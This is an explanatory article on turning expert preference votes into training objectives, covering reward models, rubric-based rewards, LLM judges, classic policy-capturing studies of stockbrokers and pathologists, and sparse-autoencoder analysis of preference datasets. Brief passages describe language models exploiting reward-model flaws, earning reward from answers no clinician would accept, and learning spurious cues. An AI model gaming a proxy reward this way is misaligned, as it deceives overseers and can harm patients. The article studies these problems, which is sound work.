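# Inferring quality criteria from expert preference data and turning them into training objectives

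## From raters' choices to a training objective

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, improve them partly by asking people to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. After many thousands of such choices, a training procedure makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer people preferred. In medicine, finance and other specialised fields, only experts can judge many of the answers, and they often apply standards they have never written down. Several research groups have tried to infer these standards from the experts' choices and turn them into a training objective.

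One such choice comes from MedArena, a website where clinicians ask two unnamed language models their own questions and vote for the answer they prefer. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a clinician's comment on two readings of what was evidently a microscope image of brain tissue. Model A identified a neurofibrillary tangle, a twisted bundle of protein in a nerve cell that is typical of Alzheimer's disease. Model B described a balloon-shaped inclusion. The clinician preferred A's answer, explaining that the structure was flame-shaped and that B had made up its finding.

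The comment makes the reason for the vote clear. Without it, we would know only that A beat B, and A might have won because it was longer, better organised or more confident in tone. Votes usually come without a comment. Clinicians on MedArena gave a written reason for only 153 of their 1,571 votes.

Preference data show which of two or more answers a rater judged better. A rater is anyone, expert or lay, who scores or compares answers. A typical record holds the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one. It does not name the rater's criteria, which are the properties, such as accuracy or clarity, by which the rater judged the answers. The choice is also a judgment, not a fact like the solution to an equation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about all preference data, noting that raters work under instructions and time pressure, that two reasonable people may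 disagree, and that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

Raters can disagree widely. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five hired raters compared each pair of general-purpose answers on a scale from one answer being much better to the other being much better. Their raw agreement was 0.489 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.878 after the team set aside outlying votes and dropped the pairs without a clear winner. Anyone who sees only the cleaned data will overestimate how much people agree.

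### Fitting a score to the choices

The standard way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if it leads by 1 point and an 88% chance if it leads by 2.

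Nobody observes these scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score, which another model then learns to raise. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction: take a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, remove its final layer, and put in its place a small component that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the whole model to reduce this loss, averaged over all pairs:

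loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when they tie, and 1.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point lower. Training therefore changes the scores most where the model has the order wrong.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a question leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so a reward of 7.2 means nothing on its own. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on pairs kept out of training, by whether its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, and by the behaviour it produces.

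A training objective is the quantity that training tries to increase or reduce. For the language model itself, the usual objective combines the reward with a restraint:

objective = average reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

The number τ sets how heavily training penalises the language model for departing from its earlier behaviour. Training includes this penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and without the penalty the language model can end up exploiting those imperfections to raise its score.

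### Explaining the choices with named features

The same formula can also serve to explain. Replace the hidden score with properties that someone has measured on both answers, and subtract one answer's value from the other's:

P(A preferred) = σ(w1 × accuracy difference + w2 × length difference + …)

This is a logistic regression on feature differences. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, ran such regressions on data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians choose between two answers and also rate each one from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness. For each criterion, they subtracted the rejected answer's rating from the chosen answer's. They then entered every pair again with the answers swapped, reversing both the sign of each difference and the outcome, so that listing order could not affect the result.

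A feature's coefficient w is the change in an answer's log-odds of winning when its lead on that feature grows by one unit and its leads on all other measured features stay the same. Each extra unit therefore multiplies the odds by e^w. With a coefficient of 1 on accuracy, a one-point lead turns even odds into about 2.7 to 1. With a coefficient of 0.5 on length, a one-unit lead turns them into about 1.6 to 1. The coefficient on length will be much smaller if length is measured in characters than if it is measured in thousands of words, so researchers usually put the features on a common scale before comparing coefficients.

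A coefficient is still only an association. A large weight on length may mean that raters like long answers, but it may equally mean that long answers tend to contain something else raters like that the regression doesn't measure, such as a warning about side effects.

A reward model is closely related to this regression. Liu and colleagues point out that when the model's last step is a simple weighted sum, fitting it is also a logistic regression. The features are then the numbers the language model uses to represent each answer internally. There are 4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, and 8,192 in the larger LLaMA 70B. These numbers have no labels, so a person can't learn anything about accuracy or length from reading the fitted weights.

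### Two routes to a training objective

The direct route fits a single opaque score to raters' choices and trains the language model on it. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the chosen and rejected answers. It also belongs to this route because no one names a criterion. This route has an advantage because choices can capture preferences that ratings miss. Wang and colleagues had raters score each answer's helpfulness as well as compare the two. In 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores, raters still consistently preferred one answer. The drawback is that everything correlated with being chosen goes into the score, including properties no one would have approved if asked.

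The other route is to recover the criteria that predict raters' choices, decide which to keep, and then build a reward from those. The reason for the extra work is to control what the reward includes. If length turns out to predict clinicians' votes, a developer can openly leave it out. But someone has to make and defend that decision, and the reward will omit anything missing from the recovered list.

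When criteria are inferred from raters' choices, the reward is often based on a rubric, a written list of criteria against which someone checks an answer item by item. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a rubric as a set of pairs, each with a criterion in plain language and a weight. Suppose a rubric for a question about a feverish infant gives 5 points for telling the parents to seek care the same day, 3 for a correct dose and 1 for plain wording. An answer that gets the dose wrong but does the rest earns 6 of 9 points, or 0.67. That number can be the reward, and the item scores show that the answer lost points for the dose, whereas a choice between two answers doesn't show how either did on each item.

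Checking thousands of answers against a rubric by hand would take too long, so developers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. *ProMedical* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which tells the model to act as an expert medical evaluator and provides a question, two answers and a set of criteria. It also tells the model to ignore style, length and fluency unless the criteria mention them, though the model may not comply. Xie and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as their reference judge and checked its item-by-item verdicts by hand on 100 answers. Agreement, weighted by each item's importance, was 90.9%, and the disagreements were concentrated in more subjective criteria such as completeness and clarity.

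*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small trial of such a reward. Training a four-billion-parameter model on rubric scores raised its average on 81 test prompts from 0.756 to 0.795, but the same prompts were used to pick the best version of the model, which inflates the result. The paper also describes rubric rewards as interpretable but not verifiable in the way a program can verify a sum. That description seems right, because rubric scoring still relies on an opaque model but confines it to narrow questions whose answers a person can spot-check.

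### Why choices do not determine criteria

All of this assumes that the criteria can be recovered from the choices, which is not always possible. Suppose that in the two-feature regression above, with accuracy and length on a common scale, the difference in accuracy equals the difference in length for every pair of answers. Then only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions, so accuracy and length weights of 1 and 0.5 fit the data exactly as well as 1.5 and 0, or 0 and 1.5. These weights describe very different raters: one who cares mostly about accuracy, one who cares only about accuracy, and one who cares only about length.

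The three come apart only on a pair that breaks the pattern, where answer A is longer but less accurate.

| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Chance that A wins when it is more accurate and longer (+1, +1) | Chance that A wins when it is less accurate and longer (−1, +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 82% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 82% | 18% |
| 0 | 1.5 | 82% | 82% |

Even a million more pairs of the old kind would not help. Statistical software will often still return an answer, because many fitting procedures add a penalty for large weights. Here the penalty would produce an even split of 0.75 each, and so a 50% chance on the new pair. That 50% comes from the penalty and carries no information about the raters. Real data are rarely this extreme, but the more closely two features move together, the less certain the weight on either.

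A good score on held-out pairs doesn't show that a system has learned the right criterion, since those pairs usually share the same pattern as the training pairs. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) demonstrated this on three benchmark control tasks. The learned rewards predicted unseen preferences accurately but led to poor behaviour when a system trained on them, even with large amounts of preference data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives a related example from the video game CoinRun, where the coin always lies at the right-hand end, so a system can learn to run right when the goal was to get the coin. Wider coverage helps, meaning pairs for which the candidate explanations predict different choices.

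How the pairs are made therefore matters as much as how many there are. *PrivMedChat* (2026) built medical preference pairs without raters. The chosen answer was a physician's actual reply, and the rejected one came from a small language model told to write as a non-expert and constrained to be plausible but consistently less specific. The method is cheap and yields some 10,000 to 50,000 pairs. But it also ties medical expertise to specificity by design, so a reward model could tell the answers apart by counting specific details, whether or not they are true.

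### What raters reward, what they say, and what follows

Even a perfect recovery of the weights would show only which criteria predict raters' judgements. Such a criterion is implicit if no one wrote it down or told raters to use it. Implicit criteria are easily confused with stated criteria, which are the ones raters say they use, and with outcomes. An outcome is a result in the world, such as a patient's survival or an investment's suitability, against which raters' judgements can be checked. A clinician might choose the longer of two answers, sincerely say they chose it for its accuracy, and be wrong about which advice would have served the patient better.

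Raters' stated reasons can be a poor guide to their choices. Wang and colleagues asked raters to justify each preference in writing, then trained one model to write out a reason before naming the better answer and another to name only the better answer. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the model that gave reasons scored 88.1 and the other scored 90.0. The explanations did not improve the prediction of choices in that experiment, though the gap is small and may only show that models are bad at imitating reasons.

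Raters' choices can also conflict with scores on explicit criteria. In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (2026), psychiatrists compared ChatGPT with MIND, a model trained on patient-education material. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 57.6% of the time, although an automated analysis rated MIND higher on accuracy, completeness, safety and other criteria. It is hard to say whether the psychiatrists rewarded polished writing or the automated analysis missed something they noticed.

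We could decide between them only with outcome data, which are scarce. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three physicians compared replies from ChatGPT 3.5 and a hospital's drug-information service to 70 real queries. All three preferred the service's replies and found factual errors more often in the chatbot's. But no one treated a patient on the chatbot's advice, so the study could not measure the advice's effects. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' ratings of accuracy and harmlessness are also proxies for clinical quality and do not measure what happens to patients.

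### Why specialised fields make this harder

Experts are few and their time is expensive. MedArena drew 357 clinicians in about eight months. They spent an average of 2.5 minutes on each pair (the median was 55 seconds), while lay visitors to a comparable public site typically spend a few seconds. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained models to sort patients' messages by urgency and by who should reply, using labels from a single physician. Training one model to imitate those labels raised its score on choosing the right responder from 0.55 to 0.58 (1 is perfect), and direct preference optimisation, which also uses the rejected labels, then raised it to 0.74. The same physician labelled the test messages, so the gain measures agreement with that physician, including the physician's habits. Small samples also make it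 harder to separate entangled features such as length and accuracy, because there may be only a handful of informative pairs, in which the longer answer is less accurate.

Lay raters are cheaper, but they cannot recognize many important errors. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) describes a question about an aunt with advanced cancer who was taking morphine and acetaminophen. A language model's answer brought up fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Most readers would probably consider this a helpful suggestion. The physician who reviewed it objected that doctors very rarely prescribe fentanyl in this situation unless several other treatments have failed, and then only together with palliative-care specialists. The physician added that the question never said the current drugs were not working.

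*Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology* compared lay and expert judgements of the same replies. Five volunteers without medical training read answers to 20 questions about enlarged prostates, ranked the chatbots' replies above the urologists' (an average rank of 2.6 against 3.9), and found them more empathetic. Two specialists found no significant difference in accuracy, but judged the chatbots' replies more complete. Accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain the volunteers' ranking, and a reward model fitted to that ranking would mainly learn to reward other differences between the chatbots' replies and the urologists'.

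## Stockbrokers, radiologists and pathologists: recovering experts' weights by regression

Decades before language models existed, psychologists began inferring experts' criteria from their judgments, because asking the experts could be unreliable. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, retells the story of a radiologist, famous for his diagnoses, who had to explain why he took a shadow on an X-ray for a metastasis (a tumour that has spread from elsewhere in the body). He replied, "Because it looks like it!" Other experts list dozens of factors with an elaborate rationale for each, but Slovic suspected that these lists may not describe what the experts actually do.

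The psychologists' alternative is known as policy capturing, where a judge's policy is the way he or she weighs information. An expert judges many cases, all described by the same short set of cues. A cue is a piece of information such as a laboratory result or a company's dividend. A regression of the judgments on the cues then estimates how much each one counts:

judgment = b0 + b1 × cue 1 + b2 × cue 2 + … + error

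The weights b serve the same purpose as the coefficients that Elhassan and colleagues estimated from clinicians' choices. Here the expert rates one case at a time, so the formula needs no logistic function. Many professional tasks have this form. *Man vs Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) mentions a psychologist who judges from a telephone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide, and a pathologist who estimates the chance of a disease from laboratory findings.

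### Two brokers and 128 invented companies

Slovic studied two young stockbrokers, each with about three years' experience. He first asked Broker A for the smallest set of factors he could comfortably base a recommendation on. Broker A picked 11 from Standard & Poor's reference reports, including dividend yield, the company's near-term prospects, price-to-earnings ratio, and recent trends in price and trading volume. Slovic then reduced each factor to two levels, such as high or low, and Broker A agreed that he could still judge a company this way.

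Slovic invented his companies because rising earnings and good prospects usually go together in real ones, as accuracy and length did in the earlier example, which makes their effects hard to separate. Eleven two-level factors combine in 2^11 = 2,048 ways, too many to judge, so he used a sixteenth of them, 128, chosen so that each factor still varied independently of every other. This smaller set mixes the effect of each factor with the effects of certain complicated combinations of factors, so Slovic had to assume that those combinations hardly matter.

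The brokers took home a notebook covering the companies and rated each company from 1 (a strong recommendation not to buy) to 9 (a strong recommendation to buy). Broker A spent ten and a half hours on the task, or about five minutes per company.

With a balanced design like this, estimating a weight takes little more than subtraction. Broker A's ratings averaged 4.53 for companies with poor prospects and 6.70 for companies with good ones, so good prospects raised the rating by 2.17 points on average.

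| Factor | Effect on Broker A's rating | Effect on Broker B's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term prospects | 2.17 | 1.11 |
| Price/earnings ratio | 1.64 | 1.68 |
| Quarterly earnings trend | 1.49 | 0.42 |
| Profit margin trend | 0.36 | 1.40 |
| Yearly earnings trend | 0.11 | 2.11 |
| Dividend yield | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Broker A had recruited Broker B as someone who picked stocks in much the same way, but their ratings correlated at only 0.32. The table shows where they differed. The yearly earnings trend had more influence on Broker B's ratings than any other factor and almost none on Broker A's. Pooling their ratings would have produced an average policy that neither man followed.

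The method can only estimate weights for cues included in the data. If a broker also cares about who runs the company, analysing these 128 cases won't reveal it. Sparse autoencoders, covered in the next section, discover features automatically. The weights may also depend on how the cues are presented. In three experiments in *Easy does it*, people gave more weight to a consumer review in a clear font, to information that was in focus, and to financial information from brokerage firms with easily pronounced names. Slovic presented every company in the same format, modelled on a Standard & Poor's report, which at least kept such influences constant across cases.

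### When one cue changes the meaning of another

The regression formula above assumes additivity, meaning that a cue adds the same amount to the judgment whatever the other cues are. Experts usually deny that they work like this. For instance, many analysts told researchers that a price change means little without the volume of trading behind it.

Dividend yield is a good test because its effect in the table is close to zero for both brokers. Broker A did use it, but in a direction that depended on profit margins. Slovic's figures imply that a high yield raised his rating by about half a point when margins were falling and lowered it by about 0.3 when they were rising. Asked to explain, he said that a generous dividend makes up for poor earnings, whereas a growing company that pays one is probably investing too little in growth. An additive model would average these two effects, so yield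 would appear to hardly matter to him.

Such interactions look less important when measured by their share of variance than by the size of their effects. Single factors accounted for about 72% of the variance in Broker A's ratings and interactions for another 7%. For Broker B the shares were 80% and 5%. Variance depends on the square of an effect, so small effects look negligible. Near-term prospects moved Broker A's rating between five and six times as far as the interaction of yield and margins did, yet accounted for 30 times as much variance. When Slovic added up the effects without squaring them, interactions made up 27% of the total for Broker A and 19% for Broker B.

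Some of those interactions may be flukes. Slovic tested all 55 pairs of factors for each broker and found five significant interactions for each, when two or three would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The best evidence that the interactions are real is that two of them, both involving trading volume, appeared in almost identical form in both brokers' ratings.

Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer (1968) had earlier applied the same technique to radiologists who judged from signs on X-rays whether a stomach ulcer was malignant. According to Slovic's summary, the radiologists often interpreted one sign in light of another, but this had only a slight effect overall, and an additive combination of signs predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses. That conclusion rests on shares of variance, which Slovic came to think were psychologically misleading, so the interactions between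 signs may have mattered more than they seemed to.

### Do experts know their own weights?

After the ratings, Slovic asked each broker to divide 100 points among the 11 factors according to how much each had influenced him. Broker A's answers matched his fitted effects very closely, and Broker B's matched his less well. Both men's answers were far from the shares of variance, which exaggerate the gap between major and minor factors. Slovic took this as a reason to prefer the unsquared effects, assuming that experts should have some insight into their own judgments. That is reasonable, but the close match for Broker A cannot then also be independent proof of his insight.

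There is other evidence that Broker A knew what he was doing. Of the 11 factors he had asked for, six had a significant effect of their own and another four took part in significant interactions. Only the number of shares outstanding did neither. Slovic found it noteworthy that only six factors had an effect of their own, since the broker had given a detailed reason for including each of the 11.

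In a larger comparison, *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972) had brokers and students judge stocks described by eight two-level factors and then divide 100 points among the factors. *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions* (John and Edwards, 1978), a review of ways to measure such weights, reports that the brokers' average stated weights correlated at 0.34 with the average weights fitted to their judgments, compared with 0.79 for the students. Slovic guessed that the students had only recently learned to evaluate stocks and still knew which steps they were taking, whereas the brokers evaluated them more or less automatically.

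This finding, if it holds, is a problem for anyone who plans to ask senior experts for their criteria, but it should be treated with caution. Slovic and colleagues asked readers to treat the experiment as an illustration of a method because their sample was limited. The two correlations also compare group averages, which can hide both perceptive and oblivious individuals. Correlation is also a crude way to compare weights. John and Edwards point out that weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001 on two cues correlate perfectly with weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999, although the first judge almost ignores the second cue and the other treats the two almost equally.

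Their review argues that earlier writers had made too much of the gap between stated and fitted weights. One of its examples is a 1971 field study of job seekers by Huber, Daneshgar and Ford. Each person rated descriptions of jobs on five attributes and also stated how much each attribute mattered. For experienced people, the fitted weights reproduced the ratings better than the stated ones did (a correlation of 0.80 against 0.62). For inexperienced people, the stated weights did better (0.67 against 0.41). This difference fits Slovic's guess about experience.

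The researchers then looked at which job each person eventually took. The stated weights had ranked that job first for 10 of the 15 experienced people and 8 of the 15 inexperienced ones, compared with 7 and 2 for the fitted weights. These numbers are small, and people often took a job because the one they wanted was gone. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that weights inferred from people's judgments are always closer to what they want than the weights they state. The section on business proposals discusses whether stated criteria help a language model imitate an expert, which is a separate question.

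### Hodgkin's disease and the overall rating

All these studies measure how well a model describes the judge. In *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination*, Einhorn (1972) tested whether the judge is right. Pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated separate features of the tissue and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Einhorn could compare both kinds of rating with how long the patients lived.

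The pathologists' overall ratings did not predict survival, but their ratings of separate features did when a statistical formula combined them. The pathologists were therefore seeing relevant information in the tissue but losing it when they combined the features into an overall rating in their heads.

This matters a great deal for what one chooses to fit. Two regressions are possible with such data, and they use the same ratings of features as cues:

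overall severity = a0 + a1 × feature 1 + a2 × feature 2 + …

survival = b0 + b1 × feature 1 + b2 × feature 2 + …

Policy capturing estimates the a's. It could recover the pathologists' weights perfectly and still be useless for predicting survival, because the weights themselves were wrong for that purpose. A reward model trained on experts' overall preferences has the same limitation, since more data and a better fit bring it closer to the a's. Estimating the b's requires recorded outcomes.

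Doctors want to know how severe a cancer is largely because of what it means for the patient, so a severity rating unrelated to survival loses much of its value. The pathologists' ratings might still have been accurate descriptions of how diseased the tissue looked under the microscope. Einhorn could not have done his analysis with the overall verdicts alone, so anyone collecting preference data would do well to ask experts to rate separate criteria as well.

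### Models that beat the judge they copy

A model fitted only to an expert's judgments, with no outcome data, often outperforms the expert. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reviews the evidence on this effect, which psychologists call bootstrapping.

In one of the best-known cases, Goldberg studied 29 judges who had doctorates in clinical psychology or were advanced students of it. They used patients' scores on a personality test to predict whether a later diagnosis would be neurosis or psychosis. Goldberg fitted an additive model to each judge's predictions, without using the diagnoses. For 26 of the 29 judges, the model's predictions correlated more strongly with the diagnoses than the judge's own did. The average gain was small, from a correlation of 0.28 to 0.31.

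In his 1972 paper, Dawes writes that he "was wrong" to give the obvious explanation, noise, in 1971. According to that explanation, a judge is sometimes tired or bored, has a headache, or has just seen an unusually strong case, and the regression averages these disturbances away and applies the judge's own principles with perfect consistency.

What changed his mind was an experiment he set an assistant for want of anything better to do. The assistant built additive models with random weights. The only constraint was that each cue had to count in the right direction, so that higher test scores, for example, always raised a student's predicted grades. Dawes compared 10,000 such models per dataset with the judges, with the models of the judges, with a model that weighted all cues equally, and with a regression fitted to the actual outcomes and tested on fresh cases. The figures are average correlations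 with the outcome:

| What was predicted, and who judged | Judge | Model of judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (29 clinical judges) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (80 Illinois students) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (41 Oregon students) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
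| Later faculty ratings (Oregon admissions committee) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of drawn ellipses (laboratory subjects) | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Dawes says that random weights beat the models of the judges on average. In his table, they do so in three of the five rows. The model of the judge did slightly better than random weights for the clinical judges, who were the most expert group apart from the admissions committee, and clearly better for the ellipses. So copying a judge may capture some real expertise in the weights, and Dawes was reluctant to give up the idea. But equal weights beat the model of the judge in every row. Most of the benefit seems to come from having the right cues, giving each weight the right sign and adding the cues up consistently.

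The mathematical reason is that predictions change slowly as weights move away from their best values. Dawes gives an example with four unrelated cues, where the correct formula weights the first and third twice as heavily as the second and fourth. Weighting the second and fourth twice as heavily instead still produces predictions that correlate at 0.80 with the correct ones. He developed the argument in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), where "improper" means that the weights were not fitted to the outcome.

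So accurate predictions are weak evidence about an expert's weights even when the cues are unrelated. The result also suggests that with few expert judgments, equal weights on a well-chosen list of criteria may be hard to improve on. In three rows of the table, equal weights even outperformed weights fitted to the outcomes. Dawes attributes this to the small number of cases per cue, which made the fitted weights unstable.

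Equal weights are likely to work less well for preference data, however. John and Edwards explain that equal weights do well when the cues are unrelated or tend to rise together. An option that is better on every cue wins under any positive weights. Removing all such easy cases leaves only options that each have some advantage over the others, which makes the cues negatively related, and the weights then matter again. With two competent answers to a medical question, one is often more complete and the other clearer, so a reward with equal weights could get many of those pairs wrong.

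### Fitting the judgments without describing the reasoning

An additive model may fit an expert's judgments well even if the expert never adds anything up. Imagine a clinician who approves an answer only if both the diagnosis and the dose are right, and suppose that the four possible combinations of right and wrong are equally common. Score approval as 1 and rejection as 0. The best additive model is then

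predicted approval = −0.25 + 0.5 × (diagnosis right) + 0.5 × (dose right)

The additive model accounts for two thirds of the variance, even though the clinician's rule strictly requires both cues. Dawes explains that additive models approximate almost any rule in which a better value on one cue never lowers the judgment, and that errors in measuring the cues make the best rule look even more additive.

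Other methods yield different accounts of how experts think. Kleinmuntz recorded clinical psychologists and neurologists thinking aloud as they made diagnoses, and turned the recordings into computer programs. Slovic describes the programs as complex decision trees, in which the answer to one question determines the next question. A tree and a weighted sum can agree on most cases and still be incompatible accounts of how the expert decided.

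The usual reply is that the regression was never meant as such an account. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) introduced the word "paramorphic" for a model that reproduces a judge's conclusions but not necessarily the steps that led to them. By that standard, the model of the imaginary clinician is a fair one. Someone who wants to know more can add an interaction between diagnosis and dose, which would fit this clinician perfectly. They can also show the result to the expert and ask for an explanation, as Slovic did with Broker A.

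The reply is adequate if the aim is to predict judgments on more cases of the same kind. It is weaker if the model becomes a training objective, because training changes the answers being scored. Under the additive formula, correcting the dose adds half a point whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, but the clinician would approve the answer only if the diagnosis is also right. A language model trained on this reward could get much of it from answers that no clinician would accept, especially when one criterion is much easier to satisfy than the other.

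## Discovering what a preference dataset rewards: sparse autoencoders

Slovic could start from Broker A's own list of 11 factors, but votes on written answers come with no such list. Two replies to the parent of a feverish child can differ in dose, length, tone, warnings and much else, and a researcher who measures only the differences they think of will miss the rest. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to find the differences first, then tests which ones predict raters' choices. It applies this method to seven public preference datasets, none of them collected from specialists.

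### From two answers to 32 features

The procedure starts with a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Movva and colleagues used an OpenAI model that turns each answer into 1,536 numbers. Subtracting answer B's numbers from answer A's gives a list that represents how the answers differ, but a person can't interpret it because no single number has a particular meaning.

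A sparse autoencoder turns this record into something easier to read. It is a small neural network that squeezes its input into a short description and then tries to rebuild the input from it:

d = embedding of A − embedding of B

z = the largest entries of (W × d + b), with all the others set to zero

rebuilt d = V × z + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to bring the rebuilt d as close as possible to the original, without using the raters' choices. z has 32 entries, called features, and on average only about four are active (not zero) for a given pair. Because so few features describe each pair, the network rebuilds d most accurately when each one captures a difference that recurs in many pairs, such as one answer using bullet points where the other uses paragraphs.

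Many sparse autoencoders set negative values to zero. Movva and colleagues kept negative values, so a feature for bullet points is positive when answer A has more bullet points and negative when answer B does. They used 32 features and also tried 16, 64 and 128. Using more than 32 did not predict choices any better and produced more near-duplicates, but in one dataset it raised the number of distinct features from 24 to 72. A list of 32 is therefore a compromise and will leave out some real differences.

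The second step describes each feature in words. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strongly active and describes what separates the answers. It does this five times with different pairs, producing five candidate descriptions. For each description, a smaller model then judges which answer fits it better in 300 pairs that GPT-5 has not seen. Movva and colleagues keep the description for which these judgments correlate best with the feature's actual values, and drop the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features met this standard. When they replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way to condense data, only 4.9 did.

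This test is easy to pass, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features. The average correlation was 0.33, so the descriptions are loose, and Movva and colleagues advise using them as a starting point and then reading the pairs.

The third step is a logistic regression for each surviving feature:

P(A preferred) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × length difference)

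Including length in the regression keeps a feature from getting credit because it makes answers longer. Movva and colleagues then convert β into a gap in win rates, which is how much more often answer A wins when it has more of the feature than when B has more, at equal length. A gap of −31 points means an answer with the feature beats one without it about 34% of the time. Since each regression contains only one feature and length, features that overlap can each get credit for the same preference.

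### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences. A preference is measurable if the answers in a dataset differ on a feature, and expressed if that feature also predicts which answer raters chose. The first two steps find the measurable preferences using only the answers, and the regression then uses the votes to find which of them are expressed.

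A dataset can't reveal a criterion on which its answers never differ. Suppose that every answer shown to a group of physicians gives the correct dose. The difference in dose accuracy is then zero for every pair, so any weight on it fits the votes equally well. The physicians may care about the dose more than anything else, but they would have voted the same way if they didn't care at all. These votes would therefore give a reward model no training signal to penalise a wrong dose.

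Two of the datasets show how much the preferences a dataset can reveal depend on where its answers come from. Raters in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers come from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with a subject such as abortion at all. Community Alignment's answers come from a single model prompted to give four answers with diverse values, and they differ more in content, such as whether they mention the environment or recommend something luxurious. PRISM can therefore show how raters feel about evasive answers, while Community Alignment can show whether they want eco-friendly suggestions.

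A team planning to collect experts' votes can run the first two steps on a sample of answers before paying any experts. If a criterion that ought to matter is missing from the features, the team can create pairs that differ on it. For example, *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to insert exactly one wrong dose or wrong timing into a medical answer and leave everything else unchanged, including the formatting. The prompt was written to test automatic graders, but physicians could vote on the same kind of pair.

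Such pairs would show whether physicians notice the error and mind it, but not how much it matters compared with other criteria, because the altered answer has no advantage to weigh against the mistake. Measuring that requires some pairs in which the clearer or more complete answer contains a wrong dose.

### What raters rewarded

Movva and colleagues tested whether the features capture anything useful by using them to predict choices and comparing the accuracy with that of a reward model trained on the same data. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random pair that A won higher than a random pair that B won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

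| Dataset | Sparse features | Full embeddings | Trained reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena (visitors to a public comparison site) | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit (users' upvotes on comments) | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
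| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The paper's 67% is the average of the five shares. Calculating the share from the average AUCs instead gives about 65%. The shares vary widely, from Arena, where a handful of readable features do almost as well as the reward model, to HH-RLHF, where they miss most of what the reward model learned. Most of the loss in HH-RLHF happens before the autoencoder is applied, since even the full embeddings reach an AUC of only 0.647. Movva and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may come from whether an answer is correct for its question, which is hard to capture with features of the answer alone.

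Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. In 5,000 pairs, a language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. This is decent evidence that the features describe differences people notice. It is weaker evidence about the weights, because the language model was told to ignore direction. An explanation that praised a list would count as a match for a feature described as "uses narrative prose, not lists".

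Preferences vary widely between datasets. Direct answers and structured formatting do well in almost all of them, but a flippant joke helps an answer on Reddit and Arena and hurts it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters like an informal tone, while PRISM's raters dislike it. The conflict is sharpest over safety. In Arena, answers that refuse a request have a win rate 31 points lower, the largest effect in that dataset. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, fulfilling a harmful request lowers the win rate by 34 points. Developers often mix such datasets in training, so they may be training a model on contradictory preferences.

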